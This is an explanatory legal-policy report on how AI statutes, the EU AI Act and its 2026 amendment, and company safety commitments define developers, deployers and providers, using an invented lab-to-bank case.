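# How definitions of participation and deployment decide who is liable under AI rules

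## How a definition decides who carries a duty

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place duties on particular people for particular acts, and each law's definitions determine who those people are. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the words "provider" and "deployer", roles that its drafters took largely from product law. California and New York regulate the "frontier developer". Companies have also signed voluntary safety commitments that use their own terms. A firm that meets one of these definitions may have to publish safety plans and report accidents, and pay fines if it fails to, while a firm doing closely related work may owe nothing under the same law. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, three scholars of law and information systems, call the line between developing and deploying a billion-dollar question because each role carries different obligations and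 exposure to liability.

The definitions have to fit a production process with several stages. In pre-training, a developer runs a very large body of text, images or other data through a model and adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. Engineers measure the computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP). In 2024, Hacker and colleagues conservatively estimated that developing a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 costs around $100 million. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, that adapts the model to a task or a style of behaviour. The original developer does some of it, and customers may do more. At release, the developer offers the model in a product, lets other firms call it over the internet, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Customers can also adapt a model without changing its weights, by writing better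 instructions or connecting it to a database.

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists seven groups involved in producing, distributing and using AI: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms such as online marketplaces, and end users. One company can belong to several groups. Google, for example, rents out computing power, owns YouTube's data, trains models and sells a chatbot.

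### The running case

An invented case, used from here on, makes the different wordings comparable.

| Participant | What it does |
|---|---|
| The lab | Has annual revenue above $500 million. Trains a model with 3×10^26 FLOP and releases it. Also uses the model for its own research. |
| The cloud firm | Rents the lab the chips for the training run. |
| The tester | An outside organisation that examines the model before release. |
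| The software firm | Fine-tunes the released model with 6×10^24 FLOP and supplies the result to a bank. |
| The bank | Uses that version to assess people who apply for loans. |

All five participate in the ordinary sense that each helps build or run the system, but their shares are very unequal. The software firm's training uses 2% as much computing as the lab's did, yet biased training examples at that stage could change who gets a loan. The applicants deal only with the bank.

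### Actor, act and object

A firm has a duty only when it meets the law's definitions of the actor, the act and the object involved. For example, under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

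The object is a "frontier model", a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The act is to "deploy" the model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The actor is a "frontier developer", a person who has trained such a model or begun to. The lab meets all three definitions when it releases its model. When it gives the tester access some weeks earlier, it is already a frontier developer with a frontier model, but it has not deployed the model, because the definition of "deploy" excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. The bank is not a frontier developer because it has not trained a model. A rival lab that stopped training at 5×10^25 operations would not have a frontier model, regardless of its wealth.

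The software firm is harder to classify. It makes a product containing a frontier model available to a bank, but the definition of the actor depends on the computing power that "the person has used", and this firm used 6% of the threshold amount. A separate clause counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, which leaves some room to argue that the lab's total counts toward the firm's. The more natural reading is that the combined figure describes the model, and the firm is responsible only for the computing power it used itself. The definition's wording therefore probably excludes the firm.

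The definition of the actor can also include financial thresholds. California reserves its heavier duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, for a "large frontier developer", whose revenue together with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), borrows California's wording for "deploy" almost unchanged but requires revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development, both over three years. A young lab with high spending and little revenue would be "large" under the federal bill but not under California's law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still in committee in mid-September 2026.

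A broad definition of "deploy" can impose duties on a developer that never releases its model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make one foreseeably available to third parties, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance. It required a large developer to have a written safety protocol before deploying a model, and prohibited deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that wording, both rules would apply to a large developer that used its model only for its own medical research.

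The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops "use" from the definition, so the same lab does not deploy a model until someone outside the lab gets access. A large frontier developer must still manage catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state summaries of its assessments, by default every three months. The drafters had to write those duties separately, and they left out the ban on deploying a model when doing so would create an unreasonable risk. The governor signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

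### Fines, damages and broken promises

"Liable" has several meanings in writing about these laws. The state can seek a penalty for breach of a regulatory duty whether or not anyone has been harmed. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General may sue for it. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer must publish a transparency report but faces no civil penalty under that clause for failing to do so. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the 2025 text. New York's act gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation.

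A person who wants compensation for a loss needs a separate civil claim, usually in tort, the law of wrongful injury. In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and caused the loss. Curl and Rozenshtein blur the distinction between penalties and compensation a little when they list SB 53 among the frameworks for holding developers liable for harm and describe its $1 million as "damages". The statute provides for a civil penalty, which a loan applicant whom the bank wrongly turned down could not collect.

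A voluntary promise is weaker than a legal duty. Leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising among other things to assess and reduce severe risks from their models. A company that ignores these voluntary commitments does not break the law by that fact alone, and no court can order it to keep them on the strength of the commitments themselves, though outsiders can embarrass it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a public tracker that gave Anthropic a B– for keeping the Seoul promises and the other leading labs a C or worse.

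Under SB 53, whether a lab has a legal duty to follow its own safety policy depends on whether it meets the definition of a large frontier developer. A large frontier developer must comply with the safety framework it has written or face the same penalty. If the lab's revenue, including that of its affiliates, were $480 million instead, this rule would not require it to keep an identical promise in its published safety policy.

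### Outside the statute, inside the general law

A party that falls outside every definition in an AI statute has no duties under that statute, but it may still have duties under other laws. The duties in SB 53 add to those in other laws, relieve nobody of existing obligations and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". New York's act has a matching clause. These clauses also affect labs that the statutes do cover, so a lab cannot defend a negligence claim merely by showing that it filed its transparency report on time.

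General law bases duties on people's conduct and relationships, and mostly does not depend on the tool they use. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a lawyer, who must check citations whether they come from a legal database or a language model. They also describe a mother who sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. She alleged defects in the product's design, a claim that did not need a statute defining "developer". California has gone further with AB 316, a law that stops defendants from escaping responsibility by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

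The bank is the clearest example in the running case. SB 53 does not cover it, but the laws against discrimination in lending bind it as a lender, and it cannot pass that duty to a supplier by buying software. The liability of the cloud firm and the tester is less certain. SB 53 does not protect them from a negligence claim, but an applicant who sued them would struggle to show that either owed her a duty of care, or that renting out chips or running tests caused her loss. The general law therefore allows claims against all five participants, though some claims are stronger than others. It also works slowly and only after harm has occurred, which is much of the reason legislators write specific duties.

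### Narrow terms and broad terms

A narrow definition lets a firm tell in advance whether the law covers it and leaves a regulator with few staff only a few firms to watch. California has made this predictability an official aim. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the main definitions. When it does, it must consider whether developers can work out their status before training starts and whether outsiders can verify that status.

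The drawback is that some contributors fall outside the definition, by accident or by design. Hacker and colleagues advise companies facing the EU rules to choose models below the threshold for the strictest duties, and to use prompts and databases where fine-tuning might make them a provider. This is lawful and may even be safer. But a threshold set in dollars or FLOP can miss changes in a model's risks. An earlier Californian proposal, which they cite, treated a firm as a developer once it had spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. That test was clear, but it would not have covered someone who changed a model's risks cheaply, for instance by stripping out its safeguards.

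Companies could also use their corporate structure to avoid these duties, and drafters have tried to prevent this. California adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own, so a rich parent cannot avoid the duties by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales. The clause covers only companies under common control, so two independent firms linked by contract, one training and one selling, would still count separately. Under New York's 2025 text, if a developer transferred all its rights in a model, the buyer took over the duties. The 2026 definitions have no such rule and tie the role to whoever did the training, so they do not cover a buyer that has trained no frontier model.

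Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a definition of "data supplier" broad enough to cover companies that scrape the web could also burden Wikipedia and individual bloggers. Developers similarly object to being held responsible for harms far downstream, because the maker of an openly published model cannot supervise each of the hundreds of applications that use it. Tort theory usually places the burden on the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein accept this principle but show that it does little to settle who should carry the duty. If a chatbot gives false medical advice, the developer could have trained it to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform could have labelled the answer, and the user could have checked it. Even the cloud firm, which seems uninvolved, already measures its customers' computing use and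 can cut them off immediately, although it knows almost nothing about the people their systems affect, such as loan applicants.

So far, narrow definitions of who carries a duty have fared better politically. California's first attempt, SB 1047, placed duties on developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors, according to CSIS, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 1047 was criticised for the range of actors it covered, but one of Newsom's stated objections was that it covered too few models. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

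## The EU AI Act takes its roles from product law, 2021–2026

European product law assumes that a manufacturer designs a product for a stated purpose, checks it against the legal requirements and puts it on sale, and that the buyer then uses it according to the instructions. The European Commission applied this sequence to software when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act's main procedure is the conformity assessment, a check before a system goes on sale that it meets the Act's requirements. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that this procedure follows existing product-safety law. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

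The proposal's two main roles were the provider, who supplies a system, and the "user", who operates it. The word "user" suggested anyone typing into a chatbot, but the drafters had in mind a business, such as a bank, or a public body. The 2024 Act calls that party the "deployer" and still defines it by whether it uses the system under its own authority.

### Provider, deployer and the moment of supply

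Suppose all five participants in the running case do business in the EU. Article 3 of the Act defines the terms used to classify them.

| Term | What it requires | In the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, 3(3) | Develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, for payment or free | The lab, for its model; the software firm, for the credit system |
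| Deployer, 3(4) | Uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity | The bank |
| Placing on the market, 3(9) | Makes a system or model available on the Union market for the first time | The lab releases its model in the EU |
| Making available, 3(10) | Supplies a system or model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free | A reseller passes the credit system on to another bank |
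| Putting into service, 3(11) | Supplies a system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or for the supplier's own use in the Union | The software firm hands the credit system to the bank |

Fabiano (2025), in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, points out that a company that supplies a system under its own name is a provider even if it had someone else develop the system, so outsourcing the work does not remove the duties. The software firm is the provider of the credit system because the system carries its name. If the bank had commissioned the same system and run it under its own brand, the bank would have been the provider from the start.

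Providers have most of the duties for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they form part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Others are high-risk because their intended purpose appears in the Act's Annex III, which includes hiring, education and judging whether individuals are creditworthy. The credit system is therefore high-risk, and its provider must, among other things, manage risks, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The bank's main duties as deployer are to follow the instructions, keep logs and report problems.

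This arrangement works best when a finished product passes from maker to user. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards and that each party has a distinct role. But suppliers update AI systems after sale and customers retrain them, so the Act needs a rule to decide when a changed system is a new product and who counts as its maker.

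### How a customer becomes the provider

Product law already had such a rule for altered goods. Schnurr (2026) traces it to the Commission's "Blue Guide" on product rules in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the research centre CERRE, whose members include Apple and Microsoft. A product counts as new if three conditions are met: someone changes its performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the first risk assessment; the hazard changes or the risk rises; and someone then supplies the altered product.

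Article 25 adapts this idea. According to the AI Act Service Desk's text, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party can become the provider of a high-risk system by rebranding it, substantially modifying it or changing its purpose.

Rebranding means putting one's own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. In that case, the parties may divide the duties differently by contract. The other two rules do not provide for this, so a clause saying that "the supplier remains the provider" would probably not help a bank that had substantially modified its system.

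A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The rule applies to systems that were high-risk before the change and remain so.

The rule on changed purpose applies to systems that were not originally high-risk. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool that sends it CVs with a fixed prompt and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not altered the chat system itself, because it has given that system a purpose listed in Annex III.

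In each case the new provider takes on all the provider duties in Article 16, and the first provider stops being the provider of that specific system. A bank in this position would be provider and deployer at once. The manufacturer of a regulated product also counts as the provider of an AI safety component if it sells the component with the product under its own name.

It is hard to say how much use amounts to a new purpose. The bank's loan officers might, for example, ask a general office assistant to summarise payslips but make each decision themselves. Schnurr discusses the same problem using the example of personnel staff who have CVs summarised, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. He also thinks the rule fits AI agents badly, because an agent with access to a company's systems might begin doing high-risk work without anyone having chosen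 that purpose for it.

### The bank retrains its credit model

If the bank retrains the software firm's system on its own lending records, the bank's status depends on whether the retraining is a substantial modification, because the bank has not rebranded the system and the system was already high-risk.

The bank should start with the software firm's conformity assessment. If the firm planned for customers to retrain the system each year on their own records, and assessed the effects within set limits, the bank remains a deployer as long as it stays within those limits. If the assessment did not foresee retraining, the bank's role depends on how the new data changes the system. Schnurr gives retraining that affects accuracy across groups of people as an example of a change that can affect compliance. If the retrained system wrongly rejects more young applicants, for instance, the bank would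 probably become the provider and need a new conformity assessment. For a credit system, it would carry out that assessment itself, without an outside inspector. The Blue Guide does not require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects that a change did not affect, which would reduce the bank's work if regulators take the same approach to AI.

Many changes fall between these two. Schnurr imagines a retailer that feeds a hiring tool new kinds of staff data, adds video analysis and starts using the tool for internal promotions. He thinks these changes together are likely to be substantial, but finds smaller ones harder to classify. Routine retraining on the past year's applications may slightly shift results between demographic groups. Lowering the cut-off score in a settings menu can also change the system's risks, even with the same code and training data. The bank might well do both, and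 the new cut-off could matter more than the retraining to an applicant whose score is close to it.

The software firm has some influence over the outcome, because a broader first assessment covers more of its customers' later changes and leaves customers fewer to reassess. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that they should list which changes count as substantial and which do not, as existing guidance on medical software does.

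Even good lists would not solve the problem that arises when one AI system relies on another's output. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital links four AI systems from different suppliers. One supplier recalibrates the system that scores patients' risk before surgery. The update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients and follows a plan declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the system that monitors patients on the ward for deterioration uses those scores to set its alarms, and it may now perform worse although nobody has changed it. Because the rule applies to each product separately, it would probably not cover this effect.

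### What the 2026 amendment changed

The EU amended the Act on 8 July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The omnibus is officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The Omnibus gives the bank more time by moving the start of the duties for Annex III systems, including those in Article 25, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. If a private firm's system is already on the market by the new date, the duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. One unit sold in time also exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. The software firm therefore has a reason to sell before the deadline and limit later design changes.

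The amendment also spells out what a first provider owes to whoever takes over its role. The 2024 text required close cooperation, the necessary information and reasonably expected technical access. The new text adds that, where relevant, the first provider must:

- supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance with the provider duties
- tell the new provider about known limitations and ways in which the system fails
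- give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

If retraining the system made the bank its provider, the software firm would have to tell the bank, for example, that the system was known to be unreliable for self-employed applicants.

An exception covers a first provider that "has clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The 2024 Act already excused such a provider from handing over documentation, and the amendment makes explicit that it need not cooperate either. The software firm cannot use this exception, because its product was high-risk from the start. It would help the seller of a general office assistant if the bank turned the assistant into a loan-scoring tool against the seller's terms. The bank would then have a provider's duties but could not demand, under this paragraph, the information it needed to perform them.

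Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service may not protect the seller, however. datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, reports that such an exclusion is insufficient if the provider's examples or general presentation promote those uses. The system's intended purpose would then include them, and the seller would have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start. The Commission published this draft on 19 May 2026, and such guidelines are not strictly binding (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *AI Act Update*). They concern how to classify systems, so they do not settle how clearly a seller must word its exclusion to qualify for the exception in Article 25.

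### Suppliers without a role of their own

Fabiano counts six kinds of "operator" in the Act: providers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers, distributors and product manufacturers. A firm that only rents out computing power is none of these, and neither is an outside tester. The cloud firm in the running case therefore has no general duties under the Act for the lab's training run, however much computing power it supplies.

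Article 25(4) covers some of these suppliers by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with any third party whose AI system, model, tools, services, components or processes it uses or integrates in that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added the words "AI model", so the lab clearly has to reach such an agreement with the software firm. Suppliers that offer tools or components other than general-purpose models to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt.

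The exception for sellers that rule out high-risk use appears only in the paragraph on first providers. The bank in the loan-scoring example could therefore argue that the seller of the office assistant still supplies an AI system used in a high-risk system, and so must agree terms. The seller would reply that this reading leaves its exception with almost no effect, and the text supports both arguments.

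A cloud firm's position depends on what it supplies. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, uses the term "intermediary input supplier" for a cloud company that hosts other firms' models and offers access to them. If the cloud firm hosted the finished credit system, it would probably be supplying a service used in that system. Renting chips to the lab, perhaps a year earlier and for a general-purpose model, is much more remote from the credit system, because the lab used the chips to make a component and the system itself does not use them.

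Schnurr finds web services even harder. An AI agent may call a search engine during a task, and the search company may not know that a high-risk system is using its service. A written agreement seems impractical, and the open-source exemption does not fit because free services are not usually open source. He also fears that suppliers will refuse to serve high-risk customers if their duties look uncertain or excessive. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may publish voluntary model contract terms, which could reduce the uncertainty.

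The Omnibus made breaches of these cooperation duties punishable with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. But the new entry refers to the obligations of "providers and operators", so a toolmaker or cloud firm that fits none of the six operator roles could argue that, although it must agree terms, it cannot be fined under this entry for failing to do so.

### One harm, two tests

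The Omnibus also added two bans to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices, and they took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The other covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, except for conduct that national law permits, including legitimate red-teaming. Both bans apply to placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but paragraph 1a sets different tests for providers and deployers.

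A provider breaks the rule by supplying a system whose intended purpose is to make such material, such as a "nudification" app. It also breaks the rule by supplying a general image generator if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse. Suitable safeguards include training a system to refuse, filtering its outputs and acting on reports of abuse. A provider may still develop the technical ability to generate images. It breaks the rule by supplying the system without adequate safeguards, whether or not it wanted anyone to misuse the system.

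A deployer breaches the ban only if it uses a system in order to make the prohibited material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly safeguarded image generator for ordinary work does not breach the ban if a prohibited image appears by accident. If the agency deliberately bypasses good safeguards to make one, it is in breach and the provider may not be. This difference is practical because the provider can install filters for every customer, while the agency controls only its own use.

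The definition of "deployer" also limits the ban. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is using the system for a personal, non-professional activity and so is not a deployer. The ban on use probably does not apply, and any punishment would have to come from other law, including criminal law, which the Omnibus leaves in place. A separate test still applies to the app's provider.

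Both bans concern an "AI system". A developer that published only an image model's weights could argue that the bans did not apply because it had supplied a model, not a system. The Omnibus's preamble mentions open-source releases when discussing which corrective measures are reasonable, which suggests that lawmakers did not mean to exclude open releases altogether. But that passage is about releases of AI systems, so it does not settle whether the bans cover weights released alone.

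### Where a model ends and a system begins

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model but has no basic definition of an "AI model". Recital 97, part of its preamble, describes models as essential components of AI systems but says they need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They trace much of the confusion between the two terms to the OECD, whose definition of an AI system the EU largely adopted. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the system's environment. By 2024 its account also included almost any function that turns inputs into outputs. The OECD stated that its definition of an AI system deliberately left liability aside, but the EU uses the distinction between models and systems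 to assign legal duties.

Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface with the outside world and the configuration that connects the parts. Under these definitions, fine-tuning changes the model, and so does attaching a small trained "adapter" to the original weights. The rest of the system includes standing instructions, a searchable database and the setting that controls how much the answers vary.

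The software firm built a credit system around the lab's model and fine-tuned the model itself, so it may also have become the provider of a modified general-purpose model. The Commission issued guidelines on this question in 2025. If the firm had only written instructions and connected a database of lending rules, it would have been the provider of the credit system alone.

Safety filters, which can be simple rules or trained networks, are harder to classify. Sun and colleagues count trained filters as part of the model in some cases, but later in the paper they treat output filters in general as system components. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists filtering among the measures a model provider can use to reduce systemic risk. Companies also use "model" and "system" inconsistently. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, while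 Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filtering in the product. If the software firm switched off the lab's filters but left the weights alone, it would not have changed the model under the paper's narrower reading, though it might have made the product much more dangerous.

Other researchers start from the size of the change. Sun and colleagues describe a proposal by Pacchiardi and others (2025) to compare a model's behaviour before and after modification, by direct measurement or through proxies. Hacker and Holweg (2025) sort modifications by type, classing databases and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and heavier fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards through "jailbreaking" as substantial. Sun and colleagues object that both approaches measure a change without first identifying what changed. That criticism is fair if the law gives models and systems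 different providers. A regulator worried about harm might still prefer a test of behaviour, because it could detect the effect of a missing filter whether the filter belonged to the model or the system.

Chin and Holtman (2025) suggest that each provider state in its documentation where its model ends. Sun and colleagues support this. It would take little work and give customers a definite boundary to rely on, but it would also let the provider draw a line that affects its customers' duties. A settled boundary also would not show how much a firm must change a model before it becomes the provider of a new one, a question Sun and colleagues acknowledge their definitions do not resolve.

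## Which acts company safety commitments cover, 2023–2026

A company that makes a voluntary safety promise defines for itself which models the promise covers and whether it takes effect at training, when the company's own staff start using the model, or at release. Since 2023, the largest AI companies have made some of these promises jointly, at the urging of governments, and others individually, in policies they can rewrite.

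### Joint promises, 2023–2026

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made commitments to the Biden White House. Commitments about particular models covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time meant models stronger than GPT-4. The companies promised to test these models internally and externally before release, and to publish reports on significant new releases. They also promised to protect model weights before release. In the running case, the commitments would have covered the lab's large model but probably not the software firm's version, because fine-tuning a model for credit decisions does not make it more powerful overall. Read literally, the wording also excluded any new model slightly weaker than the best one already on sale.

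The Seoul commitments of May 2024 applied from an earlier stage of a model's development. Sixteen companies initially signed, including Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. They promised to assess the risks of their most advanced general-purpose models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. The commitments did not define "deploy", so each signatory could decide whether a model needed assessing before its own researchers used it.

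Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a newer joint promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord addresses "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", according to the passages in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each signatory agreed to:

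- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment
- have an internal team check that these controls work
- bring in an independent auditor or evaluator
- give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this

A signatory cannot postpone the controls until release, because they apply during training. The phrase "training and deploying" is less clear. A company that trained a frontier model only for its own research could argue that it was not deploying anything. The software firm does some training and supplies the result, but it is uncertain whether fine-tuning the lab's frontier model counts as "training" one.

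*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An executive order of 29 September gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence", so the companies signed before the government had defined the term in the accord's title.

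The signatories later met with officials, on 3 December, and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls a month later, by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The federal government's separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, which followed an executive order of 2 June 2026, is even harder to assess. The administration had still not published it in September, so outsiders could not check which models or acts lead to a review. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release the text.

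### Whether use by staff counts as deployment

A promise about release has no effect between the end of training and the day customers get access, a period that can last for months. Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022, decided against releasing it and kept testing it internally, according to Time's *Inside Anthropic*. Companies' safety policies differ in how they treat this period, and companies revise them often, so the date of each version matters.

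The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses "deployment" for both internal and external use. It covers every frontier model that the company plans to deploy externally. It also covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) that only staff use, if they represent a substantial increase in capability. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. If the lab adopted this policy, a research agent that it never meant to sell could be covered, but a modest improvement on an earlier agent might not be.

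Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework originally focused mainly on external launches. Before launching a model that had reached a critical capability level, the company would review a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risks were acceptable. In September 2025 the company extended this review to "large-scale internal deployments" of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The lab would then have to decide how many researchers, or how many copies of the model, make a deployment large-scale.

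Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 focuses on release but also limits what staff can do. If Meta rates a model's risk as "high", it does not release the model and allows only a core research team to access it. If Meta rates the risk as "critical", it stops development. Meta could follow this policy without deciding whether its researchers were "deploying" the model, because the policy restricts their access directly.

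Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, classed insider misuse as a deployment risk. It also committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally and instead provided for a delay if its leaders judged both that the company led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under that clause, a lab in second place could keep training even if it thought its model was very dangerous.

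### Anthropic's pause terms of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company was delaying a training run and adopting two other restrictions. He described the measures as voluntary and unilateral first steps that "we hope to formalize over time".

| Measure | What stops | Until when | What continues |
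|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model | January 2027, or later if safety work falls short | Smaller-scale research and development |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Anthropic's misuse filters improve | Sale of models already released |
| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to make future models more capable | 14 days after its training ends | Safety and security research |

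Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models, meaning how well their behaviour fits human intentions. No particular incident prompted the decision, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The commitment covers only the pretraining of one model. Under such a commitment, the lab could still give its existing model more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers, or run small experiments to design the next one. Amodei had never promised to stop such work, and in September he had explained that "pacing" did not mean halting training or technical progress, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s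 3 steps to pace AI development*.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor the evidence that it moved, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The newsletter also found an earlier mention of the delay in Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October, where the company told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there could bring legal liability, so this is fairly good evidence that a delay occurred, though it does not confirm the dates.

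Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought his model's estimate was slightly too low. Both could be right, because a company can lose much of its lead during a delay while research continues to advance the field.

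The release pause covers "general release", which is narrower than "deployment" under California's SB 53. If the lab withheld its model from the public but supplied it to the software firm, it would arguably keep a promise not to release the model generally. It would still have deployed the model under SB 53, because a third party could use it. The pause also allows the lab's own researchers to work with the model. Anthropic decides when its filters have improved enough for releases to resume. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the pause, so the pause affects their successors.

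Anthropic's 14-day waiting period restricts how its staff may use a new model. It covers models that advance the frontier of capability and starts when training ends, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If the company has found a model safe for internal use, staff may use it during this period for safety and security research, but not for work meant to make later models more capable. The aim is to give human researchers time to study a model before it helps to build the next one.

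If the lab adopts the rule and finishes training on 1 March, it may use the model for capabilities research from 15 March. The date depends on what counts as finishing, since developers often keep training a model after a usable version exists. If the lab's researchers could work with an unfinished version in February, the wait would achieve much less. The lab would also have to decide whether a small upgrade "advances the frontier". Lifland estimated that a 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in law, he estimated delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. He generously assumed that the longer wait applied to every incremental improvement. The delays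 would be shorter if the rule covered only major new models.

Research can also be hard to classify by purpose. If the lab's model writes software that makes training runs more reliable, both the safety team and the capabilities team benefit. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge where safety work ends and capabilities work begins, and Anthropic has begun working with evaluators embedded in the company. But Tech Trenches points out that he did not commit Anthropic to having anyone check the 14 days or to publishing a log of the model's use.

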